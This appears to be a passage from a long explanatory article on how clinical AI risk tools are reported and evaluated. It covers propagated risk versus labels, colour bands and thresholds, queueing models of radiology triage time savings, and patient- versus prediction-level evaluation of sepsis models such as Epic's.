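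Their other example concerns BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast scans, on which "probably benign" means a cancer risk of no more than about 2%. A tool assigns a scan a 70% probability of belonging in that category, where 1% of patients have cancer, and a 30% probability of belonging in the next category up, where 6% do. The patient's risk is 2.5%, above the ceiling of the category that the tool would report. It falls to 2% only when the probability of "probably benign" reaches 80%. The risk of 2.5% exceeds the ceiling by only half a percentage point, and Humpherys and Jones note that an error of that size in the category risks could erase the difference.

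Their clinical figures are all hypothetical, and they used no patient data. They proved that a label can be correct even when the risk is badly wrong, but they did not show how often this happens in hospitals. They want developers to report how often the label and the propagated risk would lead to different decisions, which developers can do without following up patients.

The propagated risk is reliable only if the tool's probabilities are correct and each diagnosis is equally dangerous for everyone who has it, a condition called rigidity. Suppose the chest-pain patient's blood pressure and pulse showed that any clot or tear would be mild, with a death risk of 1% for a clot and 10% for a tear. The patient's true risk would then be 1.3%, and the label's 0.1% would be a closer estimate than the propagated 4.7%.

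Even a correct 4.7% is an average over very different patients. *Diagnosis Uncertain Models For Medical Risk Prediction* (Peysakhovich, Caruana and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) studies models that estimate risk at intake, before anyone knows the diagnosis. These models underestimate the risk for patients with a rare but very dangerous diagnosis, because other patients with the same test results have something milder. The one patient in ten with a torn aorta has a 30% risk of death, and the tool shows 4.7%. That figure may be enough to decide who is seen first, but a doctor deciding whether to scan the aorta needs to know that there is a 10% chance it is torn.

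### A colour band is a threshold on display

Suppose the hospital shows risks below 5% in green, from 5% to below 20% in amber, and 20% or above in red. The chest-pain patient's risk of 4.7% is shown in green because it is 0.3 percentage points below the amber threshold. Patients at 4.9% and 5.1% get different colours, though their risks are almost the same. Amber also covers patients at both 5.1% and 19.9%, a nearly fourfold difference in risk. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, object to risk groups because everyone within a group is treated as having the same risk.

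The difference between a risk of 4.9% and one of 5.1% may not be real. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that most models give a single estimate without its uncertainty. A number printed to one decimal place can also suggest too much precision, but the colour turns a tiny difference into a change of category.

When risks are grouped into colours, the highest group can cover the widest range, which hides large differences between patients. *A guide to presenting clinical prediction models*, by Bonnett, Snell and colleagues, includes a colour chart of the one-year risk of death from a liver disease. Three of its colours each cover ten percentage points, and the fourth covers everything above 30%, so patients with risks of 36% and 79% share a colour. The chart avoids this problem by also printing the risk in each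 coloured cell. Bonnett and colleagues consider "low", "intermediate" and "high" uninformative unless readers know which risks the words stand for.

Banding also removes the ranking of patients within a colour. If 50 amber patients have a risk of 6% and another 50 have a risk of 18%, on average three of the first group and nine of the second will have the condition. Staff with time to see only 50 of the 100 would find about nine of these 12 patients if they could start with the highest risks. If they saw only the colour, they would have to pick at random, as they did with tool A's yes-or-no flags, and would find about six.

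When staff can see every patient, the importance of the missing numbers depends on the decision threshold. The table gives the net benefit for these 100 patients, in true positives. It assumes that someone who sees only amber treats each patient as having the average risk of 12%.

| Decision threshold | Acting on the numbers | Acting on amber alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 8% | 5.4 | 4.3 |
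| 12% | 3.4 | 0 |
| 15% | 1.8 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 5% both readers act on all 100 patients, and at 20% both act on none, so seeing the colour instead of the number makes no difference. The loss is greatest at 12%, in the middle of the band. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares forecasts in a similar way, by the largest advantage that one can have over another in any decision. Calibrated numbers are at least as useful as colours made from them for every decision, and more useful for some. This assumes that the reader uses the numbers perfectly, and a hurried nurse may not.

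### One risk, two correct colours

A patient with an 8% risk could reasonably be amber on a triage screen, where amber means an early second look, and green on a surgeon's screen, where the threshold for operating is 10%. If the surgeon saw the triage colour instead, it would overstate the risk for the decision to operate. A well-calibrated 8% can be used for both decisions, but each colour is valid only for the decision it was designed for.

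Wynants and colleagues use ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, to show how the choice of cut-off affects the number of missed cancers. They estimate that severe illness or death follows 95% of missed cancers, 15% of detected ones and 5% of needless operations, which gives a risk threshold of 6%. At that cut-off, ADNEX missed 2% of the cancers in their data. A cut-off of 31% produced the fewest total errors but missed 12% of the cancers. A developer who set the green zone by minimising total errors would therefore have put six times as many women with cancer in it.

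The right threshold can also change while a patient's risk stays the same. In 2013 two American heart associations lowered the accepted risk threshold for treatment to prevent cardiovascular disease, and a US government task force later raised it. Hospitals that had stored only a colour for each patient could not have applied either new threshold to old records.

A colour can still keep all the information a decision needs, provided staff can take only one action and the colour boundary lies at the right threshold for it. If a nurse gives an early second look to everyone above 5%, patients at 5.1% and 19.9% both get one, and showing the nurse the exact numbers would not change that. Wynants and colleagues generally prefer numbers, but they accept that risk groups tied to a recommended action help in emergency medicine, where there is little time to deliberate. Bonnett and colleagues give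 the example of dark red meaning referral to intensive care.

The reply fails when someone uses the same colour to make a further decision. Suppose two amber patients, with risks of 5.1% and 19.9%, both have a positive blood test that multiplies the odds of disease by five. Their risks rise to 21% and 55%. A doctor who treats at a risk of 50% or more should treat only the second patient, but can't tell from the colour which one that is. Some tools avoid this problem by giving both a number and a category. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one that gives a probability of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and one of four fixed risk categories.

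### Cut-offs by risk and by percentile

A hospital can also set its colours by rank, for instance by marking the top 10% of patients red whatever their risk, which fixes the workload. If it uses a risk cut-off instead, it fixes how many false alarms it will accept for each true positive, but the number of flagged patients varies.

The number of alerts a model produces at a fixed score can rise a lot. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used sepsis model. Three weeks after their first Covid-19 cases, the hospitals had 35% fewer inpatients than three weeks before those cases, partly because they had cancelled planned operations. But alerts at the same score rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, and the share of patients flagged rose from 9% to 21%.

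If the hospitals had flagged the top 9% each day, alerts would have fallen to about 600. Staff would have had less to do, but about 760 patients a day whose scores normally triggered an alert would have gone unflagged, at a time when the average inpatient was sicker. Wong and colleagues did not measure how many alerts were correct, so nobody can tell from their data which cut-off would have served patients better.

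A percentile is most useful when capacity is the main limit. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that aimed to offer some women an immediate reading of their mammograms. The team chose the top 10% by AI risk score to match what their staff could handle. The cut-off score, set using earlier patients, flagged 12.7% of the 4,145 new mammograms. A previous team had aimed for 14% with another model and flagged 29%. Once a hospital turns a percentile into a fixed score, the workload stays steady only if new patients resemble the earlier ones.

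A percentile also gives a patient's rank, not their risk. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* describes a program, Transpara, that scores screening mammograms from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of them getting each score. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, at most about 10% of those who score 10 can have it, even if the program ranks everyone perfectly. A reader may still take a 10 to mean that cancer is almost certain.

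### When the risk estimates are wrong

Poor calibration makes both numbers and risk-based colours misleading. Suppose green means a risk below 5%, and a tool halves every risk. A patient whose true risk is 8% then appears as "4%" or as green. A doctor who knows about the error can double the number but can't correct the colour, because green now covers every true risk below 10%. This kind of error doesn't affect percentile colours, because the ranking of patients stays the same.

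Errors that affect one group more than another also distort percentile colours, because they change the ranking. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, followed up 24,427 screening mammograms scored by a later version of Transpara, which turns a score from 1 to 98 into "low", "intermediate" or "elevated". Among women with an "elevated" result, 13.6% of those without earlier breast procedures had cancer, compared with 5.5% of those who had had breast surgery and 4.9% of those with only a biopsy clip, a small metal marker left in the breast.

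Cancer was about equally common in all three groups, at roughly eight per 1,000. An "elevated" label was less likely to indicate cancer in the women with surgery or clips because the tool gave them more than twice as many false alarms. The two lower figures are rough because they are based on only 17 cancers, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. A radiologist who reads "elevated" the same way for every woman will overestimate the risk for those with surgery or a clip, and replacing the word with the tool's score would not fix that.

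## Queueing models: time saved as the measure of a triage tool

Triage software for scans changes the order in which radiologists read them, so the most it can offer a patient is an earlier reading. The US rule, 21 CFR 892.2080 (full text on FindLaw), therefore requires makers to provide evidence such as faster review, but it sets no minimum number of minutes. Under the rule, every scan must stay in the queue. The software may alert chosen clinicians but may not point to a spot on the image, and its label must give the algorithm's diagnostic accuracy alongside the evidence on triage.

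Makers of diagnostic software have to run a different kind of test. For software that assesses possible cancers, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* requires proof that clinicians read scans more accurately with the software. Detection software, which marks suspicious spots, must meet the same requirement. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which does not cover triage software, advises makers of detection software to test it with clinicians, since even the size and number of the marks may affect how people read the image.

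*From X-Rays to AI*, a chapter from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, shows the difference in its table of cleared devices. For two chest X-ray triage tools, the table lists sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and time to notification (13.1 seconds for one and 30 seconds for the other), but no test with clinicians. For a detection tool, it lists a study in which 24 clinicians read 238 cases with and without the software, and for a diagnostic tool, a similar study with ten clinicians and 54 brain scans.

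Companies still have to submit such evidence before they sell a new tool. In October 2025, a petition asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software, including triage software, from this review, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the FDA refused in April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale.

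### Time to notification is not time to review

Aidoc's BriefCase software flags CT scans that may show a blood clot in the lung. Its 2019 FDA clearance summary, republished on the Innolitics website, covers 51 scans in which both the reviewers and the software found a clot. On average, the software's alert arrived 3.9 minutes after the scan, and radiologists working without it opened the scan after 64.1 minutes. According to the summary, the software can save an average of 60.2 minutes, "assuming the radiologist receives a notification" and acts on it immediately.

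The estimated time saving depends mostly on that assumption. The 3.9 minutes end when a message appears on a screen, while the 64.1 minutes end when a person opens the images. A radiologist who is halfway through another scan or has four other alerts waiting will take longer to open them. The comparison also leaves out every clot that the software missed. The 64.1-minute figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 36.6 to 91.5, because it comes from few scans.

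By 2024 Aidoc had a version with a mean time to notification of 26.42 seconds, down from 78 seconds for the previous version, according to its FDA summary. This time covers fetching the scan, removing the patient's identity, uploading the images, analysing them and sending the alert. A radiologist who reacts at once can therefore get to the scan about 52 seconds sooner, but the faster alert probably saves the patient no time if the radiologist is busy for the next ten minutes.

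How long a flagged scan waits depends on how many scans arrive, how many people are reading them and how many other scans the software has flagged. This wait can be calculated with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

### The FDA's model of a reading queue

FDA researchers built a model called QuCAD for this purpose. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, treat the radiologists as servers and the images as customers. The user enters the tool's sensitivity and specificity, the prevalence of the condition, the rate at which scans arrive, the average reading times, the number of radiologists and the share of emergencies that go first whatever the software finds. The calculation then has four steps:

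1. Divide the arriving scans into emergencies, flagged scans and unflagged scans. Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence determine the sizes of the last two groups.
2. Work out how likely each possible queue is, such as two flagged and five unflagged scans, from the rates at which scans arrive and radiologists finish them.
3. Turn the average number of scans in each group into an average time, using Little's law: the number of customers in a system equals their arrival rate times the time each spends there. Subtracting the reading time leaves the wait.
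4. Average the waits of patients with the condition. If the sensitivity is 90%, nine-tenths of them have the wait of flagged scans and one-tenth the wait of unflagged scans.

The queueing model's output is the average wait of patients with the condition when the tool is on, minus their average wait when it is off. A negative result means the tool saves them time.

Step 2 needs an approximation when there are several priority groups. Thompson and colleagues checked it against a simulation, and the two agreed. The simulation sent each patient through two queues, one with the tool and one without, with the same reading time in both.

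Thompson and colleagues modelled a tool with 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity in a clinic with a disease prevalence of 10% and one radiologist, who takes ten minutes to read a scan. They put the saving in waiting time at about 2 minutes when arriving scans fill 30% of the radiologist's time, and at "about an hour" when they fill 80%. The second figure can't be right, since patients in that clinic would wait only 40 minutes on average without the tool. The standard formulas give savings of about 3 and 36 minutes, and a plot in the same paper shows about 36 minutes for nearly identical settings. The paper's conclusion that a triage tool helps most in a busy clinic with too few staff still holds.

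### A queue with one radiologist

QuCAD assumes that a radiologist drops the current scan as soon as a flagged one arrives. Many would finish the current scan first, which makes the queue non-preemptive. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for this case that are simple enough to work by hand.

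Suppose one radiologist takes ten minutes a scan on average, 10% of patients have the condition, and the tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags nine of the ten patients with the condition in every hundred, and nine of the 90 without it, so 18% of all scans. When five scans arrive each hour, they fill 50 minutes of it, or 83% of the radiologist's time. A newly arrived scan has to wait 8.3 minutes on average just for the radiologist to finish the one in hand. The formulas divide this figure by the share of time left over:

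- without the tool: 8.3 / (1 − 0.83) = 50 minutes
- flagged scans: 8.3 / (1 − 0.15) = 9.8 minutes
- unflagged scans: 8.3 / [(1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.83)] = 58.8 minutes

The 0.15 is the share of the radiologist's time spent on flagged scans (18% of 83%). The table compares this clinic with a quiet one that receives two scans an hour.

| Mean wait in minutes | Five scans an hour | Two scans an hour |
|---|---|---|
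| Everyone, without the tool | 50 | 5.0 |
| Flagged patients | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| Unflagged patients | 58.8 | 5.3 |
| All patients with the condition, with the tool | 14.7 | 3.7 |
| All patients without the condition, with the tool | 53.9 | 5.1 |

Patients with the condition save about 35 minutes in the busy clinic and a little over one minute in the quiet one. The same tool is used in both, with the same sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and PPV, so a buyer could not tell from those figures alone whether the benefit would be large or negligible.

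The 14.7-minute average combines two very different waits. Nine in ten patients with the condition wait about 10 minutes. The tool misses the tenth, who waits about 59 minutes. That is nine minutes longer than without the tool, because other scans move ahead of the missed one.

The tool doesn't shorten the average wait either, which is 50 minutes over all patients with or without it. In every 100 patients, the ten with the condition wait about 353 minutes less in total, and the other 90 wait about 353 minutes more in total. A scan waits longer when others move ahead of it, even if the software doesn't move it down the list. This applies to BriefCase, whose FDA summary notes that the software does not "de-prioritize cases".

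Hiring a second radiologist for the busy clinic would help far more than the tool. Without the tool, the average wait for everyone would fall from 50 minutes to about two. Adding the tool would then save patients with the condition about 40 seconds.

If the radiologist stopped reading the current scan whenever another was flagged, as QuCAD assumes, patients with the condition would wait about 8 minutes on average instead of 15. Mastrianni and colleagues found a similar gap in their simulations, where interrupting increased the time saved by about 25% in a moderately busy clinic. Interrupting also makes the radiologist repeatedly lose track of half-read scans, and neither model includes the errors this might cause.

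### Which threshold saves the most time

The formulas can be rearranged to separate the tool from the clinic:

time saved = W × ρ × (1 − prevalence) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) / (1 − f × ρ)

W is the wait without the tool, ρ is the share of the radiologist's time spent on all scans, and f is the share of scans that the tool flags. This version holds for one radiologist who spends the same time on every kind of scan. W × ρ is about 42 minutes in the busy clinic and less than 2 minutes in the quiet one, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two clinics.

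The tool's performance appears in the formula mainly as the Youden index (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which does not reflect how harmful a miss is. Judging a tool by the average wait of patients with the condition has a similar weakness. This measure counts false alarms only through the delays they cause those patients, and leaves out the longer waits of everyone else.

Aidoc tested the 2024 version of BriefCase at five thresholds, so its results can show how the choice of threshold affects waiting times. The table applies the sensitivity and specificity at each threshold to the busy clinic above, with five scans an hour and a prevalence of 10%.

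| Sensitivity / specificity | Accuracy | PPV | Mean wait with the condition | Mean wait if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% / 86.7% | 88.0% | 45% | 10.4 min | 61 min |
| 97.7% / 91.9% | 92.5% | 57% | 10.8 min | 58 min |
| 94.4% / 94.4% (default) | 94.4% | 65% | 12.1 min | 57 min |
| 91.6% / 96.5% | 96.0% | 74% | 13.2 min | 56 min |
| 86.0% / 98.3% | 97.0% | 85% | 15.5 min | 55 min |

As accuracy rises from 88% to 97%, patients with the condition wait about five minutes longer. The least accurate setting gives them the shortest wait, although more than half of its alerts are false. With tools A and B from the earlier example, at the same 2% prevalence, patients with the condition would wait in this queue about 13 minutes with tool A and 25 minutes with tool B, even though B has much higher accuracy.

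Lowering the threshold saves time only up to a point. A tool that flags nobody saves no time, and neither does one that flags everybody, because the flagged scans then form the original queue again. Below some threshold between these extremes, the extra false alarms delay patients with the condition by more time than the extra correct flags save them.

### Predicted and observed savings for lung clots

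Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared QuCAD's predictions with records from a university hospital in Chicago, which had installed BriefCase for lung clots. They used 4,694 scans from the 23 months before installation and 6,558 from the 29 months after. For patients with a clot, they measured the time from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report.

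| Patients with a lung clot | Working hours | Nights, weekends and holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to report, before | 68.9 min | 44.8 min |
| Mean time to report, after | 46.7 min | 42.0 min |
| Observed saving (95% confidence interval) | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) |
| Saving predicted by QuCAD (95% range) | 29.6 min (23.2 to 38.1) | 2.1 min (1.8 to 2.6) |

Both predictions fall within the confidence intervals of the observed savings. Both observed savings are far below the 60 minutes in the 2019 clearance summary for the same product. One measure stops when the radiologist opens the scan and the other when the report is ready, but this difference doesn't affect the saving if reading a scan takes as long with the tool as without it.

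The fit between model and records is weaker evidence than it appears from the table, because the researchers didn't know how many radiologists were on duty. The hospital's timestamps don't show the number, and the department's radiologists recalled that it was typically three or four. The predictions in the table assume three. With four, QuCAD predicts almost no time saved during working hours.

Three radiologists would have been close to their limit. During working hours, a scan of any type arrived every 2.17 minutes on average and typically took about 6.2 minutes to read, which would keep three people busy about 95% of the time. Near that limit, small changes in the number of arrivals have large effects on the queue. Three people cannot keep up if scans arrive more often than about every 2.06 minutes, and the average gap for a day was often shorter than that. The study therefore shows that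 the model can reproduce the saving with plausible staffing. To forecast the saving before buying the tool, a hospital would first need to count its radiologists.

The observed savings are also open to question because the researchers had to discard 5,327 of the 16,579 scans, nearly a third, whose records put the report before the end of the scan. Staff entered the end times by hand, sometimes late. The discarded scans were mostly those with fast reports, so the remaining ones probably overstate the usual wait. Thompson and colleagues argue that this barely affects the difference between the two periods because they treated both alike. That is plausible, but the argument would fail if staff became more or less prompt at entering end times over the years.

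A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes. The second period ran to April 2022 and included most of the Covid-19 pandemic. The small saving outside working hours is some reassurance, since a general speeding-up of the department should have saved time then too. However, the difference between the savings during and outside working hours, about 19 minutes, has a margin of error of roughly 21 minutes either way, so it could be zero.

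The average may also hide who benefited. In working hours, the median time to report fell by 13 minutes, from 35.4 to 22.4, a considerably smaller drop than in the mean. The slowest 2.5% of reports took more than 425 minutes before the installation and more than 199 after it. Much of the average saving thus seems to come from fewer very long delays, which may be what a triage tool should prevent.

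In the model's mixed queue, the software analysed only the CT scans for lung clots, about 2% of everything these radiologists read. Its specificity on those scans was 89.9%, but false alarms made up only about 0.2% of all the other scans in the queue, so they delayed hardly anyone. The same specificity would be far more disruptive in a department where the tool analysed every scan.

Some earlier studies of software for lung clots found that it saved time, and others found no saving. The Chicago study suggests that the results differed because some hospitals were busier than others. In the model, one fewer radiologist and a slightly different flow of scans could increase the tiny saving outside working hours to nearly an hour.

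### Several tools and several diseases

QuCAD counts only the patients whose condition the tool looks for, though others in the queue may be just as ill. Mastrianni and colleagues extended the model to queues with several diseases and several tools. Their main example uses brain scans and covers three emergencies: a blocked large artery, subdural bleeding (beneath the brain's outer covering) and subarachnoid bleeding (in the space around the brain). One radiologist reads every scan, at 30 minutes each. The tools' sensitivities and specificities, all between 91% and 94%, are averages over FDA-cleared devices.

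A single tool for blocked arteries shortens the wait for patients with a blocked artery and lengthens it for patients with subdural bleeding. The saving is always larger than the delay. But if the hospital sets the tool's threshold so low that it flags nearly every scan of the arteries, the delay for subdural bleeding grows to about 50 minutes. Adding a second tool for subdural bleeding turns that delay into a saving and only slightly reduces the time saved for patients with blocked arteries.

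In the third scenario, subarachnoid bleeding has no tool, so these patients wait longer while the other two groups move ahead. When scans fill 80% of the radiologist's time, the non-preemptive formulas give an average wait of 120 minutes for everyone without software. With both tools on, patients with a blocked artery wait about 38 minutes, those with subdural bleeding about 37, and those with subarachnoid bleeding about 140. Mastrianni and colleagues had ranked subarachnoid bleeding as more urgent than subdural for the sake of the example, so patients with subdural bleeding go ahead of more urgent ones because their condition has a tool.

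The hospital can put all flagged scans in one fast lane in order of arrival, or rank them so that a suspected blocked artery always goes before a suspected bleed. Ranking saves a little more time for blocked arteries and a little less for bleeds. It barely changes the wait for subarachnoid bleeding, which comes after both groups either way.

The tool for subdural bleeding analyses the same type of scan and occasionally flags a subarachnoid bleed as a subdural one, which moves the patient to the front of the queue. The flag counts as a false alarm and lowers the tool's specificity, even though the patient is seriously ill. At a low enough threshold, these errors are so common that patients with subarachnoid bleeding save time overall.

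Researchers have not yet confirmed the extended model with hospital records. To test it, they would need to know every condition in the queue and when each scan arrived, was opened and was reported. Some inputs are also guesses, such as the 30% share of scans that show the arteries, for which Mastrianni and colleagues found no published figure. The direction of the effect is more dependable than the minutes in the example, because it follows from one radiologist being able to read only one scan at a time.

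### What the models assume and leave out

Both models assume that scans arrive at random around a constant average rate. The Chicago data fitted this well within each day's working hours. Reading times fitted the assumed pattern less well for patients with clots, partly because individual radiologists saw so few of them. A department with a rush every morning would have longer queues during the rush than its daily average suggests, and a triage tool would save more time then.

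In these models, the baseline without software is a queue read in strict order of arrival, except for declared emergencies. In many hospitals, though, the referring doctor already marks some scans as urgent, and radiologists read those first. If the doctor has marked the same patients that the tool would flag, the tool saves less time than the models predict.

The models also assume that radiologists always follow the tool's order and read each scan at the same speed as before. A radiologist who has seen many false alarms may stop responding to flags, and one who expects to find a clot may search a flagged scan for longer. If flagged scans without a clot took 15 minutes instead of 10, every scan behind them would wait longer.

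Finally, the measured time ends when a radiologist opens the scan, or at the latest when the first report is ready. Somebody still has to read the report, find the patient and start treatment. Thompson and colleagues convert minutes saved into less disability after a stroke, but they do so by linear extrapolation from earlier treatment data, assuming that every minute saved in the queue brings treatment forward by a minute.

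## Tests on stored records and written cases

Queueing formulas take a tool's sensitivity and specificity as given. Researchers usually measure them by running the tool on stored hospital records or written descriptions of patients. They then compare its output with what happened to the patients or with experts' answers. The researchers' decisions about what to count can change the results as much as a better tool would.

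### Counting by patient or by prediction

Software that reads X-rays gives each image one score, but sepsis-monitoring software recalculates every patient's score throughout the day. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to count patients or scores before they calculate sensitivity. The current version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems builds into its electronic health records, updates each score every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 93 scores per patient at the University of Michigan's hospital.

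Suppose a model scores a patient every 15 minutes. The scores are above the alert threshold for one hour on Monday morning, then stay low, and sepsis begins on Wednesday evening. Counting by patient gives one correct alert, more than two days early. If we count by prediction with a four-hour window, the four high scores on Monday are false alarms because no sepsis followed within four hours, and the 16 low scores just before onset are misses. A second patient has high scores for ten hours and never gets sepsis, which counts as one false alarm by patient and 40 by prediction.

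Wong, Currey and colleagues counted both ways at four US health systems. At each one, they set the threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the patients with sepsis before it began. The number needed to evaluate is the number of alerts that staff must check to find one true case, or 1 divided by the PPV. (For tools A and B in the earlier example, it is about 11 and 1.8.)

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
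|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC by patient | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC by prediction, 4-hour window | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| PPV by patient | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV by prediction, 4-hour window | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Number needed to evaluate, 4-hour window | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Number needed to evaluate, 12-hour window | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Number needed to evaluate, rest of stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

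The right window depends on what staff do after an alert. If a nurse hurries to the bedside, only sepsis in the next few hours matters, and the nurse would make 24 to 69 trips per case. If the hospital puts the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the relevant figure is four to eight per case.

The gap between the two methods can be much wider. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every correct one when scored by patient, but an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every correct one when scored by prediction with an eight-hour window. Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. Muting alerts for eight hours in this study lowered the AUROC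 to 0.53, close to chance, probably because early false alarms silenced the alerts that would have come just before sepsis.

They argue that counting by patient makes a model look better than it is, partly because it ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. Patients without sepsis also go home sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with it, which leaves less time for a false alarm.

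The prediction-level AUROC of 0.62 is well below the 0.75 to 0.86 in the table. The model version and the method of calculation may explain more of this gap than the hospitals do. Tuttle and colleagues tested a version that Epic had not adjusted to local records, and they calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay, then averaged the results. An AUROC calculated over all hours together is higher if the model scores patients higher on arrival, when most sepsis begins, than on their third day.

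### Why AUROC is a poor guide to warning scores

A hospital choosing a warning score needs to know how much work it will cause. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, argue that AUROC (also called the C-statistic) doesn't show this because it leaves out prevalence. Leaving out prevalence is reasonable for most tests, since their evaluators don't know which patients doctors will order them for. But a warning score runs on everyone on the ward, and about two in 100 of these patients deteriorate on a given day. At that prevalence, a score with 99% sensitivity has a PPV of about two-thirds if its specificity is 99%, but one-third if its specificity is 96%.

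Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two invented scores, Red and Blue, each at a workable threshold:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 70% |
| PPV | 11% | 30% |
| Number needed to evaluate | 9 | 3 |
| Alerts per day per 100 patients | 16 | 6 |

Red has the higher AUROC, but staff would answer nearly three times as many alerts. If each check took ten minutes, Red would use 2 hours 40 minutes of staff time a day and Blue one hour. Romero-Brufau and colleagues therefore recommend reporting sensitivity with the PPV, the number needed to evaluate or the alerts per day, for every threshold a hospital might use.

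Romero-Brufau and colleagues consider Blue the more useful score, but this is a judgement about harm. Per 100 beds, Red would find about one more deteriorating patient every three days but raise ten more alerts a day, or roughly 30 extra checks for each extra patient found. A hospital with a well-staffed emergency team might accept those checks to prevent a cardiac arrest. Romero-Brufau and colleagues themselves accept a PPV below 50% in a warning score, since a false alarm leads only to a brief assessment.

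Alerts per day is also not enough on its own to judge a score, since a score that never triggers an alert creates no work. According to Romero-Brufau and colleagues, very few alerts are also a problem because staff forget how to respond to them.

### Alerts that follow the doctor's suspicion

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, which the researchers call substantially worse than the developer's figure.

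Epic and the researchers who tested its sepsis prediction tool had defined sepsis and dated its onset differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but considered its definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes, imprecise.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much timing matters. They tested the first version three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital, each time with an earlier cut-off for the scores that counted.

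| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until clinicians first ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. An alert at that point counts as a success in most tests but gives the doctor no new information.

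Some of the drop occurred because the model also had less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC still fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Perhaps 0.09 of the Epic model's drop of 0.15 therefore came from the scarcity of early data and the difficulty of the task.

Becker's Hospital Review reported that the model's "accuracy" had dropped to 62%, but that figure was its AUROC. Its accuracy at the hospital's alert threshold was roughly 75%. An Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations had studied the model in clinical settings with different workflows and published positive effects on patients.

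### The current Epic model

In 2022, Epic released version 2, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both on the same 227,091 hospital visits, and AUROCs were 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 and 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2. When they excluded scores that came after a clinician's first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the health system.

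Version 2 doesn't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so these results from Wong, Currey and colleagues exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Some of these patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff needed no alert, but a buyer who reads "60% sensitivity" would not expect them to be left out.

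The threshold score that gave 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts, or miss far more cases, than it expected.

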